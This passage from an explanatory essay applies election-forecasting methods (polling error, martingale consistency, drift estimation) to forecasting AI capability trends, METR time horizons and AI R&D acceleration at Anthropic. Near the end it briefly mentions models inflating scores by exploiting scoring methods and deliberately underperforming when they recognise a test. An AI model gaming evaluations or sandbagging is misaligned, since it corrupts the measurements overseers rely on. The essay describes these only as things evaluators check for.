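| Assumed final error | Clinton's chance, Wang's distribution | Clinton's chance, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.8 points | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 points | 95% | 99% |
| 2.6 points | 80% | 84% |
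| 5 points | 68% | 70% |

The margin is the same in every row. Wang assumed a small error because the Meta-Margin had missed by only 0.6 points on average over the previous six presidential elections. In an update, Wang accepted that an error of 1.1 points was more reasonable, which gave a 95% probability of winning, but didn't change the code because the election was so close. Wang wrote that a 5-point error in all the state polls had no precedent in the data.

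Clinton lost, and any error of more than 2.6 points in the wrong direction was enough for that, so the error did not have to reach 5 points. Tierney and Volfovsky's estimate of 2 points on Clinton's share corresponds to about 4 points on the lead, because in a two-party share one candidate gains whatever the other loses.

Other forecasters saw a similar race in 2016. HuffPost noted that November that FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times both had Clinton ahead by roughly 3 points. Yet *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists very different election-morning probabilities of a Clinton win: 72% at FiveThirtyEight, 91% at the New York Times, 98% at the Huffington Post and 99% at Princeton. Trump's chances ranged from 1% to 28%, mostly because the forecasters made different assumptions about error.

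Trump's victory was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast, which gave Clinton a 72% chance, as under Princeton's, which gave her 99%. That is strong evidence against the 99% forecast, though one election cannot show that 72% was right. A probability as extreme as 99% implies that polls almost never share a large error. Evidence for that has to come from past elections, of which Wang had six, rather than from more polls.

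Wang argued that the difference between 91% and 99% hardly mattered, because the site was meant to direct volunteers and donations to closer contests. The difference matters a great deal to someone who has to prepare for the unlikely outcome, because a 9% chance is nine times as high as a 1% chance.

### The 2024 dispute over how far opinion can move

In July 2024 forecasters argued about the other source of uncertainty, movement before election day. FiveThirtyEight's new model gave Biden a 53% chance of beating Trump. Nate Silver, who had left FiveThirtyEight and taken his model with him, gave Biden 28%, and the Economist gave him about 25%. FiveThirtyEight and the Economist had nearly identical polling averages, with Trump at 51.6% and 51.3% of the two-party vote.

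In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Silver objected that FiveThirtyEight had estimated poll movement from campaigns since 1948. He argued that voters are now so polarised that few are open to persuasion and the polls settle earlier. FiveThirtyEight had also used state polls, whose statistical noise can look like movement. As a result, its model gave Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by ten points or more, compared with 1.4% in Silver's model.

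Polls moved much more in earlier campaigns. In 1976 Jimmy Carter once led Gerald Ford by 30 points but barely won. According to Gelman's *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024), the polls moved about 9 points in the last 70 days of the 1976 campaign and about 3 in the same period in 1988. In 2016, Wang's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?*, from the Princeton Election Consortium, put the spread within a campaign at up to 6 points before 2004 and under 3 since.

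Silver's position has the better explanation behind it, but the calm period contained only five presidential elections. A forecaster who uses nothing else assumes that whatever made 1976 and 1988 possible has gone for good. The longer record protects against that mistake at the price of a vaguer forecast. (The same choice arises with benchmarks, where the recent pace and the long-run pace differ.)

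Allowing for more movement in the polls can pull a probability towards 50%, but it also gives the prior more weight, which can change the favourite. Suppose the polls put a candidate 2 points behind, while a prior based on economic and political conditions suggests a 2.5-point win with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. If the poll-based forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points, the polls get 74% of the weight and the combined forecast puts the candidate 0.8 points behind. If the forecaster allows for enough extra movement to raise that standard deviation to 10 points, the polls get only 20% of the weight and the combined forecast puts the candidate 1.6 points ahead.

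Silver estimated that the polls got roughly 70% of the weight in his own model and 15% in FiveThirtyEight's. But he noted that FiveThirtyEight's published range for the prior was wider than its range for the polls, which should have given the polls more weight. In Wisconsin, FiveThirtyEight's final forecast was more favorable to Biden than either the polls or the prior, and Silver suspected a bug. Gelman, in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, thought the correlations between states were a more likely cause, and saw the assumption about large swings as central to the dispute.

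Gelman also noticed that the roles had once been reversed. In August 2020, when Silver still ran FiveThirtyEight, its 95% interval for the margin in Florida was 32 points wide, while the Economist's, from a model Morris helped to build, was 22. Each forecaster had favoured the wider range while at FiveThirtyEight, and Gelman speculates that working there may encourage caution. The reversal illustrates how much judgement goes into a spread. The election never tested the two July forecasts, because Biden withdrew that month.

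### Should a good forecast jump around?

A forecast can be checked for consistency before anybody knows the result. Today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. If p(t) is the probability at time t, then for any later time t + s

E[ p(t + s), given everything known at t ] = p(t).

A forecaster who is sure of saying 80% tomorrow already has a reason to say 80% today. So if today's forecast is 70%, tomorrow's may be different, but its average over everything that could happen, weighted by probability, must be 70%.

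Polls don't have to behave this way. Gelman and colleagues give the example of 1988, when a well-informed political scientist could have expected the polls to shift towards George H. W. Bush. A good forecast that July would already have included the expected shift.

This property limits how often large reversals can happen. Gelman, Goodrich and Han (2024), in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election*, note that a fall from 90% to 10% should be very unlikely. A short calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose a fraction q of all forecasts at 90% later fall to 10%, and the rest end in victory, at 100%. The later forecasts must still average 90%, so 0.1q + (1 − q) = 0.9, and q is one ninth. In the long run, at most one ninth of a consistent forecaster's 90% forecasts can fall to 10%.

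Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, thought the 2016 forecasts had broken the rule. His *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017) treats a forecast as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the candidate wins. If the price swings too much, a trader can buy from the forecaster when it is low, sell when it is high and expect a profit. Taleb also argued that when the outcome is very uncertain, the probability should stay near 50% and barely react to new polls. Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, made a similar complaint about FiveThirtyEight, whose probability of a Clinton win, by Madeka's account, fell from 90% in August to 55% in October.

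Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepts half of Taleb's argument. For a given lead, more uncertainty about future movement brings the probability of winning closer to 50%. But if opinion is that volatile, the lead will also vary more widely, which pushes the probability away from 50%, and in a random walk the two effects cancel.

Clayton proves this with a race that starts as a tie. Halfway through, the lead has the same standard deviation as the movement still to come, because equal amounts of time produce equal amounts of uncertainty. The probability of winning depends only on the lead divided by the standard deviation of the remaining movement, so it doesn't matter whether opinion moves by a tenth of a point a day or a millionth. The halfway forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so large swings in the forecast are normal in a close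 race.

Clayton adds that any forecaster who keeps to one probability model and updates it correctly will automatically satisfy the martingale property. The swing Madeka describes is also weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems. By the same calculation as before, a consistent forecast at 90% can fall to 55% in up to 22% of cases, and Madeka chose the two dates after seeing the whole campaign.

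However, Clayton's defence covers only forecasters who update in this way. Gelman and colleagues concede that neither FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model nor their own Economist model fully did. The Economist model, for example, used the latest economic figures without allowing for how those figures might change by November, and they expect this made it too confident of a Biden victory early on.

Taleb's suspicion can still be useful as a test over many forecasts. For a consistent forecast that starts at probability p, the squared daily changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a starting probability of 70%, that sum is 0.21. A forecast that jumps by 5 points every day for 100 days reaches 0.25 before the result is known. One such campaign could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose totals regularly exceed p(1 − p) is overreacting to news. Anyone who updates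 a benchmark forecast after each new model can run the same check.

### Too few elections

A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. In an election that really is a toss-up, a forecaster who ignores the polls and says 50% every day until the result is known will pass the martingale test. Measuring accuracy requires election results, and the United States elects a president only once every four years.

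Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of ten independent elections. Even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the share of favourites who win has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or 14 percentage points. Gelman and colleagues point out that anything from five to nine wins would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 84 elections, or 336 years at one election every four years.

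Extreme probabilities are even harder to check. A forecaster who always says 95% should be wrong about once in 20 presidential elections, or once every 80 years, and one who always says 99% should be wrong about once every 400 years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) studied the problem formally in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, and Grimmer wrote in The Independent (Uganda) that even under assumptions very favourable to forecasters, checking their forecasts could take decades, centuries or perhaps millennia.

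State results provide more data, but ten elections in 50 states provide much less information than 500 independent results would, because one shared polling error can affect most of the states in a given year. FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration chart with hundreds of thousands of predictions, one for each contest on each day. Gelman and colleagues object that these predictions came from far fewer contests, in only a few election years.

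Forecasters can learn more from each election by predicting the vote share instead of only the winner. A model that misses a candidate's share by 4 points has made a sizeable error even if it predicts the right winner, and an easily predicted landslide still shows how far off the polls were. However, each presidential election adds only one new national observation of the error that all the polls share.

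## How fast does uncertainty grow as the forecast looks further ahead?

An election forecaster can assume that future changes in opinion will average zero, but changes in the frontier AI score average well above zero. The score's average rate of rise on the chosen scale is its drift. Forecasters call unpredictable departures from that average shocks, and these add up over time, like the daily steps in Linzer's election model.

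Forecasters have to estimate the true drift from a short history, so their estimate will be somewhat off. An error of one ECI point a year hardly matters in a forecast for next month, but it makes a ten-year forecast wrong by ten points.

### Two sources of spread

Let y(t) be the frontier score at step t, on a scale with no ceiling, such as log-odds, ECI points or doublings of the time horizon. A step can be a month, a quarter or a year. The simplest model with a drift is

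y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + n(t + 1),

where μ is the drift and n is the shock in that step. The shocks are independent of each other, average zero and have standard deviation K.

After h steps, the score has risen by hμ plus the sum of h shocks. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to hK².

The forecaster estimates μ as the average rise over the past m steps. That average contains m old shocks, which give it a variance of K²/m. The same mistake then enters the forecast at every future step. After h steps it is h times as large, and its variance is h² times as large. Since past and future shocks are independent, the two contributions add up to

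variance of the forecast error = K²(h + h²/m).

The two sources of error contribute equally when the lead time, h, equals the number of steps used to estimate the drift, m. If the forecaster estimates the drift from five steps, each source contributes 5K² at five steps ahead. At much shorter lead times, the shocks dominate and the typical error grows with the square root of the lead time, as in an election. At much longer lead times, the drift error dominates and the typical error grows in proportion to the lead time.

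The table uses invented figures, with shocks of 2 ECI points a quarter and a drift estimated from the past five quarters.

| Quarters ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from drift error | Typical error | Typical error if the drift were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 40 | 80 | 11.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 80 | 320 | 20.0 points | 8.9 points |

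To reduce the drift error, a forecaster needs a longer record over which the drift stayed the same. Measuring more often within the same period doesn't help, because the average rise depends only on the first and last scores. Over five years, sixty monthly changes give the same drift estimate as five yearly ones, though they give a better estimate of K.

Error in the estimated drift contributes h/m times as much variance as the shocks, where h is how far ahead the forecast looks and m is the length of the record used to estimate the drift. In December 2026, the era of reasoning models is about two and a quarter years old. If a forecaster estimates the drift from that era alone and looks one year ahead, drift error contributes 44% as much variance as the shocks. With a seven-year record, it would contribute 14% as much.

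The forecaster also has to estimate K, and five steps may happen to be unusually calm. To allow for this, the forecast needs a t-distribution, as in Wang's 2016 model, here with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With m = 5, a 95% interval has to reach 2.8 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of 2.0. (Error in today's measured score, the level error, comes on top of all this.)

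### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this formula on the costs of technologies including transistors, solar panels and milk. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs showed no statistically significant fall, leaving 53, most of them chemicals. They used the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady yearly percentage fall into a constant drift.

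They ran a large set of back-tests, which are forecasts made with only the data available at a past date and then compared with what happened. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. They divided each error by the estimated K to pool results from more and less volatile technologies.

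Many of these forecasts overlap, so their errors are far from independent. To see how much scatter to expect, Farmer and Lafond simulated histories of the same lengths as the real ones, ran the same forecasts on them and compared the resulting errors with those from the real data.

The errors grew with lead time much as h + h²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

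n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t − 1),

where the v's are independent and θ is the fraction that carries over. Shocks that persist cancel out less. At long lead times this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, and the typical error rises by 38%. The corrected model matched the real errors at nearly all lead times, though at one and two years the real errors were near the top of the expected range.

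Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors fit the observed ones, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies, the average was about 0.25, and the observed errors were larger than that value predicts. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something else, such as changes in drift. Still, choosing θ this way did not guarantee that a single value would fit the errors at 20 different lead times, and it did.

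The correction can change a probability substantially. Using 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the shocks are assumed to be independent, the same calculation gives 1.3%.

In their data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, whereas for milk both figures were about 0.02. A forecaster who doubles the assumed pace of AI progress should therefore also consider larger shocks. Longer estimation windows gave smaller errors, up to the 16 years of changes that the main comparison covered, which suggests that most of the drifts were fairly stable.

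*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later tested whether forecasts improve on a plain time trend if they assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. On 51 of the same technologies, this model predicted costs only slightly better than a time trend did, even though it used the true future production figures. Cumulative production mostly grew at a steady rate, so it added little information beyond the date. An AI forecast could similarly use training compute instead of the date, but this would probably help little until compute's growth rate changed.

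### What carries over to AI benchmarks

The derivation works for prices, ECI scores or any other quantity, as long as the scale is one where the drift is constant and the shocks are independent. Farmer and Lafond's values for K and θ are for yearly industrial costs, so an AI forecaster has to estimate new ones.

Even the sign of θ is uncertain for a frontier score. After one exceptional model, the record may stand for months, so a large rise tends to precede a small one. This pattern would make θ negative, and errors would grow more slowly than the basic formula predicts. But a new training method can lift several releases in a row, which would make θ positive and errors grow faster.

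Farmer and Lafond also had data from dozens of different industries. A set of 53 AI benchmarks provides much less information, because one strong model can raise many scores at once. Records also typically move in jumps, unlike costs, and a bell curve describes these jumps badly over one month but better over a year.

The choice of technologies may also have made the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over their whole history, including the years used to test the forecasts. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would meet that criterion. The equivalent for AI would be to leave out benchmarks on which progress later stalled.

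### The pace of the time horizon

The model so far has a constant drift, but estimates of the time horizon's doubling time make this hard to believe. Most of the estimates below come from METR. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated one for 2025 alone, and *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, recorded the figure METR gave after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two estimates for the same period when it moved to a new version of its task set.

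| Date of estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | about 7 months | Kwa et al. |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 4.4 months | Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | since 2023, old tasks | 5.4 months | METR |
| January 2026 | since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 months | METR |
| February 2026 | since 2023 | 4.0 months | *AGI Progress Journal* |
| November 2026 | recent pace | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

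The fall from seven months to 3.6 exaggerates how much progress sped up, because the estimates cover different periods. In January 2026, METR's doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was still about six and a half months on both the old and the new tasks. Switching to the new tasks was enough to cut the estimate for the period since 2023 by a fifth. But part of the change is real, since Greenblatt found a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

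The human completion times behind the measure seem to have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with several treatments of those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every time horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. One untested possibility is that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and the trend too slow.

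The scale could also have distorted the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly grows between 2 and 30 minutes, so time horizons would have risen quickly through that range without any change in research. But this cannot explain the fast pace since March 2025, when the frontier had already reached about an hour.

The speed-up may apply to fewer fields than the table suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Automatically checked answers suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Answers in biology are harder to check, so a forecaster working on a biological threshold has much less reason to adopt a 3.6-month doubling time.

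The assumed doubling time can decide a forecast. Over 18 months, the time horizon grows sixfold if it doubles every seven months and 32-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra weighed the older trend against signs of a faster one. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

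Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence of a new trend. By November the longest time horizon among public models was 27 hours, close to the forecast's original median. Cotra may have given up on the forecast too soon, though the comparison is loose because METR had moved to harder tasks by then.

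### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about a change of pace comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on staffing, training compute, AI use and unreleased models. They then compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

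The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that the rate was about twice the earlier one on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

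That range leaves a wide spread in a forecast. If the earlier pace was 10 points a year, multiplying it by 1.5 to 2.8 gives a later pace of 15 to 28 points a year. The low and high forecasts are 13 points apart after one year and 26 after two, not counting any shocks.

The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic's acceleration would be smaller than it appeared.

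Including unreleased models can also change the forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a single upward step when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. That reading is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. The alternative, a faster rate of progress, implies a very different forecast, because a step raises every later score by the same amount while a faster rate raises later scores by more and more. Someone who sees only public models could take months to tell the two apart.

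*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

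For Anthropic's AI research threshold, a forecaster has to predict the drift itself, because the threshold depends on whether progress has doubled. A factor of 2 lies well inside METR's interval, so even with this much access, the measurement alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already passed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

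### Will progress speed up again or slow down?

Progress could keep accelerating because better models do more of the research that produces the next models. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much AI must already be helping. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole speed-up must come from better software, so Cotra assumes software progress is two to three times as fast as it was.

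Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where they matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). Without extra compute, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. This is close to the gain of about twelve that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. If the next models multiply research labour again, progress will speed up further, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

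By the same argument, progress would slow again if AI's labour contribution levelled off. Faster research uses up easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI would have to add more and more labour just to keep progress at twice its earlier pace.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the recent speed-up in AI progress could continue or fade. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which is strong evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments stops extra labour from helping. But the shortage could limit progress later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Davidson also attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. Some of that gain may be temporary, because a company can only once go from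 using little of its compute for reinforcement learning to using a lot.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other forecasters cannot fully check this conclusion.

There is a related dispute about the shape of the time-horizon trend. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that an AI able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so each doubling must eventually take less time than the one before. A physicist who reads its blog replied that the AI would only need a time horizon longer than any human career, which a trend with a constant doubling time will eventually reach.

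At short lead times, it matters little whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Two doublings then take 6.8 months, compared with 7.2 at a constant pace. Ten doublings take 23 months, compared with 36 at a constant pace, and by month 36 the shrinking doubling time makes the time horizon infinite. Even at the constant pace, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to 80,000 hours, roughly the work in a 40-year career, in about three and a half years.

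Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated changes in the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt recalls reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours that month. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and METR then found a factor of about 2 at Anthropic.

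### Three ways to allow for a changing pace

The simplest remedy is to estimate the drift from recent data only. Suppose scores rose by 6 ECI points a year for four years and then by 14 a year for two. The average over all six years is 8.7 points a year. If the recent pace continues, a forecast based on that average will be 5.3 points too low after one year and 16 too low after three.

Using only the last two years removes this error but makes the estimate noisier. With shocks of 4 points a year (equivalent to 2 points a quarter in the earlier table), the formula gives these typical errors from noise alone.

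| Estimation window | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4.3 points | 8.5 points |
| 2 years | 4.9 points | 11.0 points |
| 6 months | 6.9 points | 18.3 points |

Here the two-year window is clearly justified, but the six-month window is not, because it adds a lot of noise and the pace did not change within the last two years. In February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the previous six months of data. At that pace, a time horizon of 12 hours would have grown to roughly 770 hours by 20 November, when METR reported 27 hours on its new tasks.

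Choosing the window of past data is also a judgement, as it was in the 2024 election dispute over whether to learn from all campaigns since 1948 or only recent ones. A forecaster who starts the window where the line seems to bend will find sharp changes of pace more often than they occur. Using a short window still means assuming that the new pace will last.

Another remedy is to let the drift wander, so that it follows a random walk of its own:

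μ(t + 1) = μ(t) + w(t + 1),

where w is a small random change with standard deviation q. A change in the drift affects every later step, so early changes have the most time to build up. After h steps, they add a variance of

q²·h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6,

which is roughly q²h³/3 when h is large. With shocks of 2 points a quarter and drift changes of 0.5, the wandering adds about half as much variance as the shocks after one year. After three years it adds more than three times as much.

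A model of this kind gives recent scores more weight without a sharp cutoff, and its forecasts allow for changes that have not happened yet. But it requires estimating one more quantity, q, from a history with only one or two visible changes of pace, and small differences in q make large differences to a long-range forecast. The basic version also allows the drift to become negative, which is impossible for a record, but letting the logarithm of the drift vary randomly instead avoids this. Farmer and Lafond note that a changing drift can make squared errors grow faster than h². Since they saw no such growth in 20-year cost forecasts, a cubic term could make AI forecasts too wide if progress is as regular as it was in those industries.

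The third remedy is to assign probabilities to several scenarios for the pace and average the results. Suppose the proxy line is three doublings above today's best time horizon and the lead time is nine months. Each scenario below has a typical error of 0.8 doublings around its expected rise. For simplicity, the last column gives the chance that the time horizon is above the line at the end of the nine months.

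| Scenario | Doubling time | Weight | Expected rise | Chance of being above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the long-run pace | 7 months | 25% | 1.3 doublings | 2% |
| Recent pace continues | 3.6 months | 50% | 2.5 doublings | 27% |
| Further acceleration | 2.4 months | 25% | 3.75 doublings | 83% |

The weighted average is 34%. A forecaster who considered only the recent pace would estimate 27%. That estimate is lower because it leaves out the fast scenario, which accounts for most of the chance of an early crossing.

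A mixture can represent possibilities that a bell curve handles badly, such as progress either slowing sharply or accelerating, with little chance of anything in between. It also shows the reasons for the forecast, so someone who disagrees can change a weight and recalculate.

The main weakness is the choice of weights, which comes largely from judgement and can have the most influence on the result. The probability falls to 20% with weights of 50% on the slow scenario, 40% on the recent pace and 10% on acceleration, and rises to 52% if the slow and acceleration weights are swapped.

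New data can correct the weights, but slowly. The standard method multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of the observed result under that scenario, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose the time horizon has risen by 1.7 doublings after six months, almost exactly what the recent pace predicts. Starting from the weights in the table, the weight on the recent pace continuing rises from 50% to 69%, and the other two scenarios still have about 15% each.

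Forecasters can combine these remedies. For a lead time of a few months, a drift estimated from the past two years is a reasonable start, because a wandering drift or gradual acceleration has little time to affect the forecast. At a year or more, the forecaster should add scenarios and publish their weights with the result. Back-tests can show which estimation window or value of q would have worked best in the past, but they help little in choosing the weight for a scenario in which AI research keeps accelerating itself, because the historical record contains at most the beginning of one such episode.

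## How wrong can today's measured margin be?

Drift and shocks describe how a frontier score will change, but a forecaster also needs to know where it stands today. Like pollsters, testers rely on a sample. They watch a model attempt some tasks and infer how it would do on all tasks of that kind. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, or the method may be biased in one direction, as the polls were in 2016. The resulting mistake about today's frontier is the level error, and it exists even when the lead time is zero.

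### Too few tasks

If a model solves a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At a score of 50%, that is 5 points with 100 tasks and 1.1 points with 2,000. The gap between two models' scores is noisier. With 2,000 separate tasks for each model, its 95% interval extends about 3 points either side. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand tasks. Comparing the models' results on the same tasks, task by task, reduces this noise because an unusually easy or hard sample then affects both scores.

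Tests of dangerous abilities can be far smaller. OpenAI's fresh set of browser flaws for Astra had only 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that on small tests, the usual error bars, which rely on a bell curve, contain the true value less often than they should. In the extreme case, a model solves all 20 tasks and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model that solves only 86% of such tasks would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

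Testers sometimes run only part of a large benchmark to save money. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated the smallest gap between two models that such a sample can reliably detect. For random questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, that gap was 6.6 points with 50 questions and 4.4 with 100. One method of choosing questions more carefully reduced the 50-question gap to 4.0.

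Running the same tasks again reduces uncertainty much less than adding new ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, a model's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If the correlation between runs is 0.7, six runs on one task carry as much information as 1.3 independent runs. In March, METR (2026) judged the choice of tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often a factor of two in both directions.

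### Errors in the human times

A time horizon also depends on how long people take to do each task, and METR often has to estimate this. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid measured time. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Even measured times vary a lot. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

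METR's standard analysis treats these times as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with uncertainty in the times included, and the intervals around the time horizons became only 14% wider. Mistakes that differ from task to task mostly cancel out over 228 tasks.

Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings (log₂ 2.3), or about four months at the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months and more than eight months at the older pace of one every seven months. The calculation is not evidence that METR has made such an error. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the uncertainty is mainly about the trend line's height rather than its slope.

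Some known biases make measured time horizons too short, while others make them too long. METR uses only successful human attempts, and counting failures as evidence that a task takes longer would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR says it excludes failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons (METR, 2026). But the tasks with the longest recorded times probably take less time than recorded, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of the figure.

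How much the error in today's margin matters depends on what the proxy line represents. If the line is a time horizon that METR might publish next June, using the same tasks and human times, that figure will carry much the same error as today's, so the error mostly cancels. It does not cancel if the line stands for a real month of expert work.

Critics argue that the errors are much larger at higher success rates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, estimates that METR's 80% time horizons are off by a factor of ten. That is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace, which would ruin a six-month forecast but hardly affect one for 2040.

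### Scores that understate ability

A poor prompt, missing tools or too little computing power can make a model score lower than it is able to. These errors all push the score down, so averaging 20 badly run benchmarks still gives a result that is too low.

METR tries to prevent this by choosing and adjusting each model's scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks. After the main runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It also looks for runs in which the model inflated its score by exploiting the scoring method.

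When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on its older set of tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes under the old system to 6.0 under the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed by more than chance would explain. On the newer set of tasks, METR compared three models and found little difference between the systems. These results are reassuring about the choice between two competent set-ups, but they are weak evidence about how much a determined attacker could add to one model's capabilities with months of work.

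Models may also underperform deliberately when they recognise a test, a possibility for which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes improved automated monitoring.

### Leaked and faulty tasks

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, makes a score too high. One check is to compare results with and without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's set. Removing them changed most models' time horizons by 5% to 10%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

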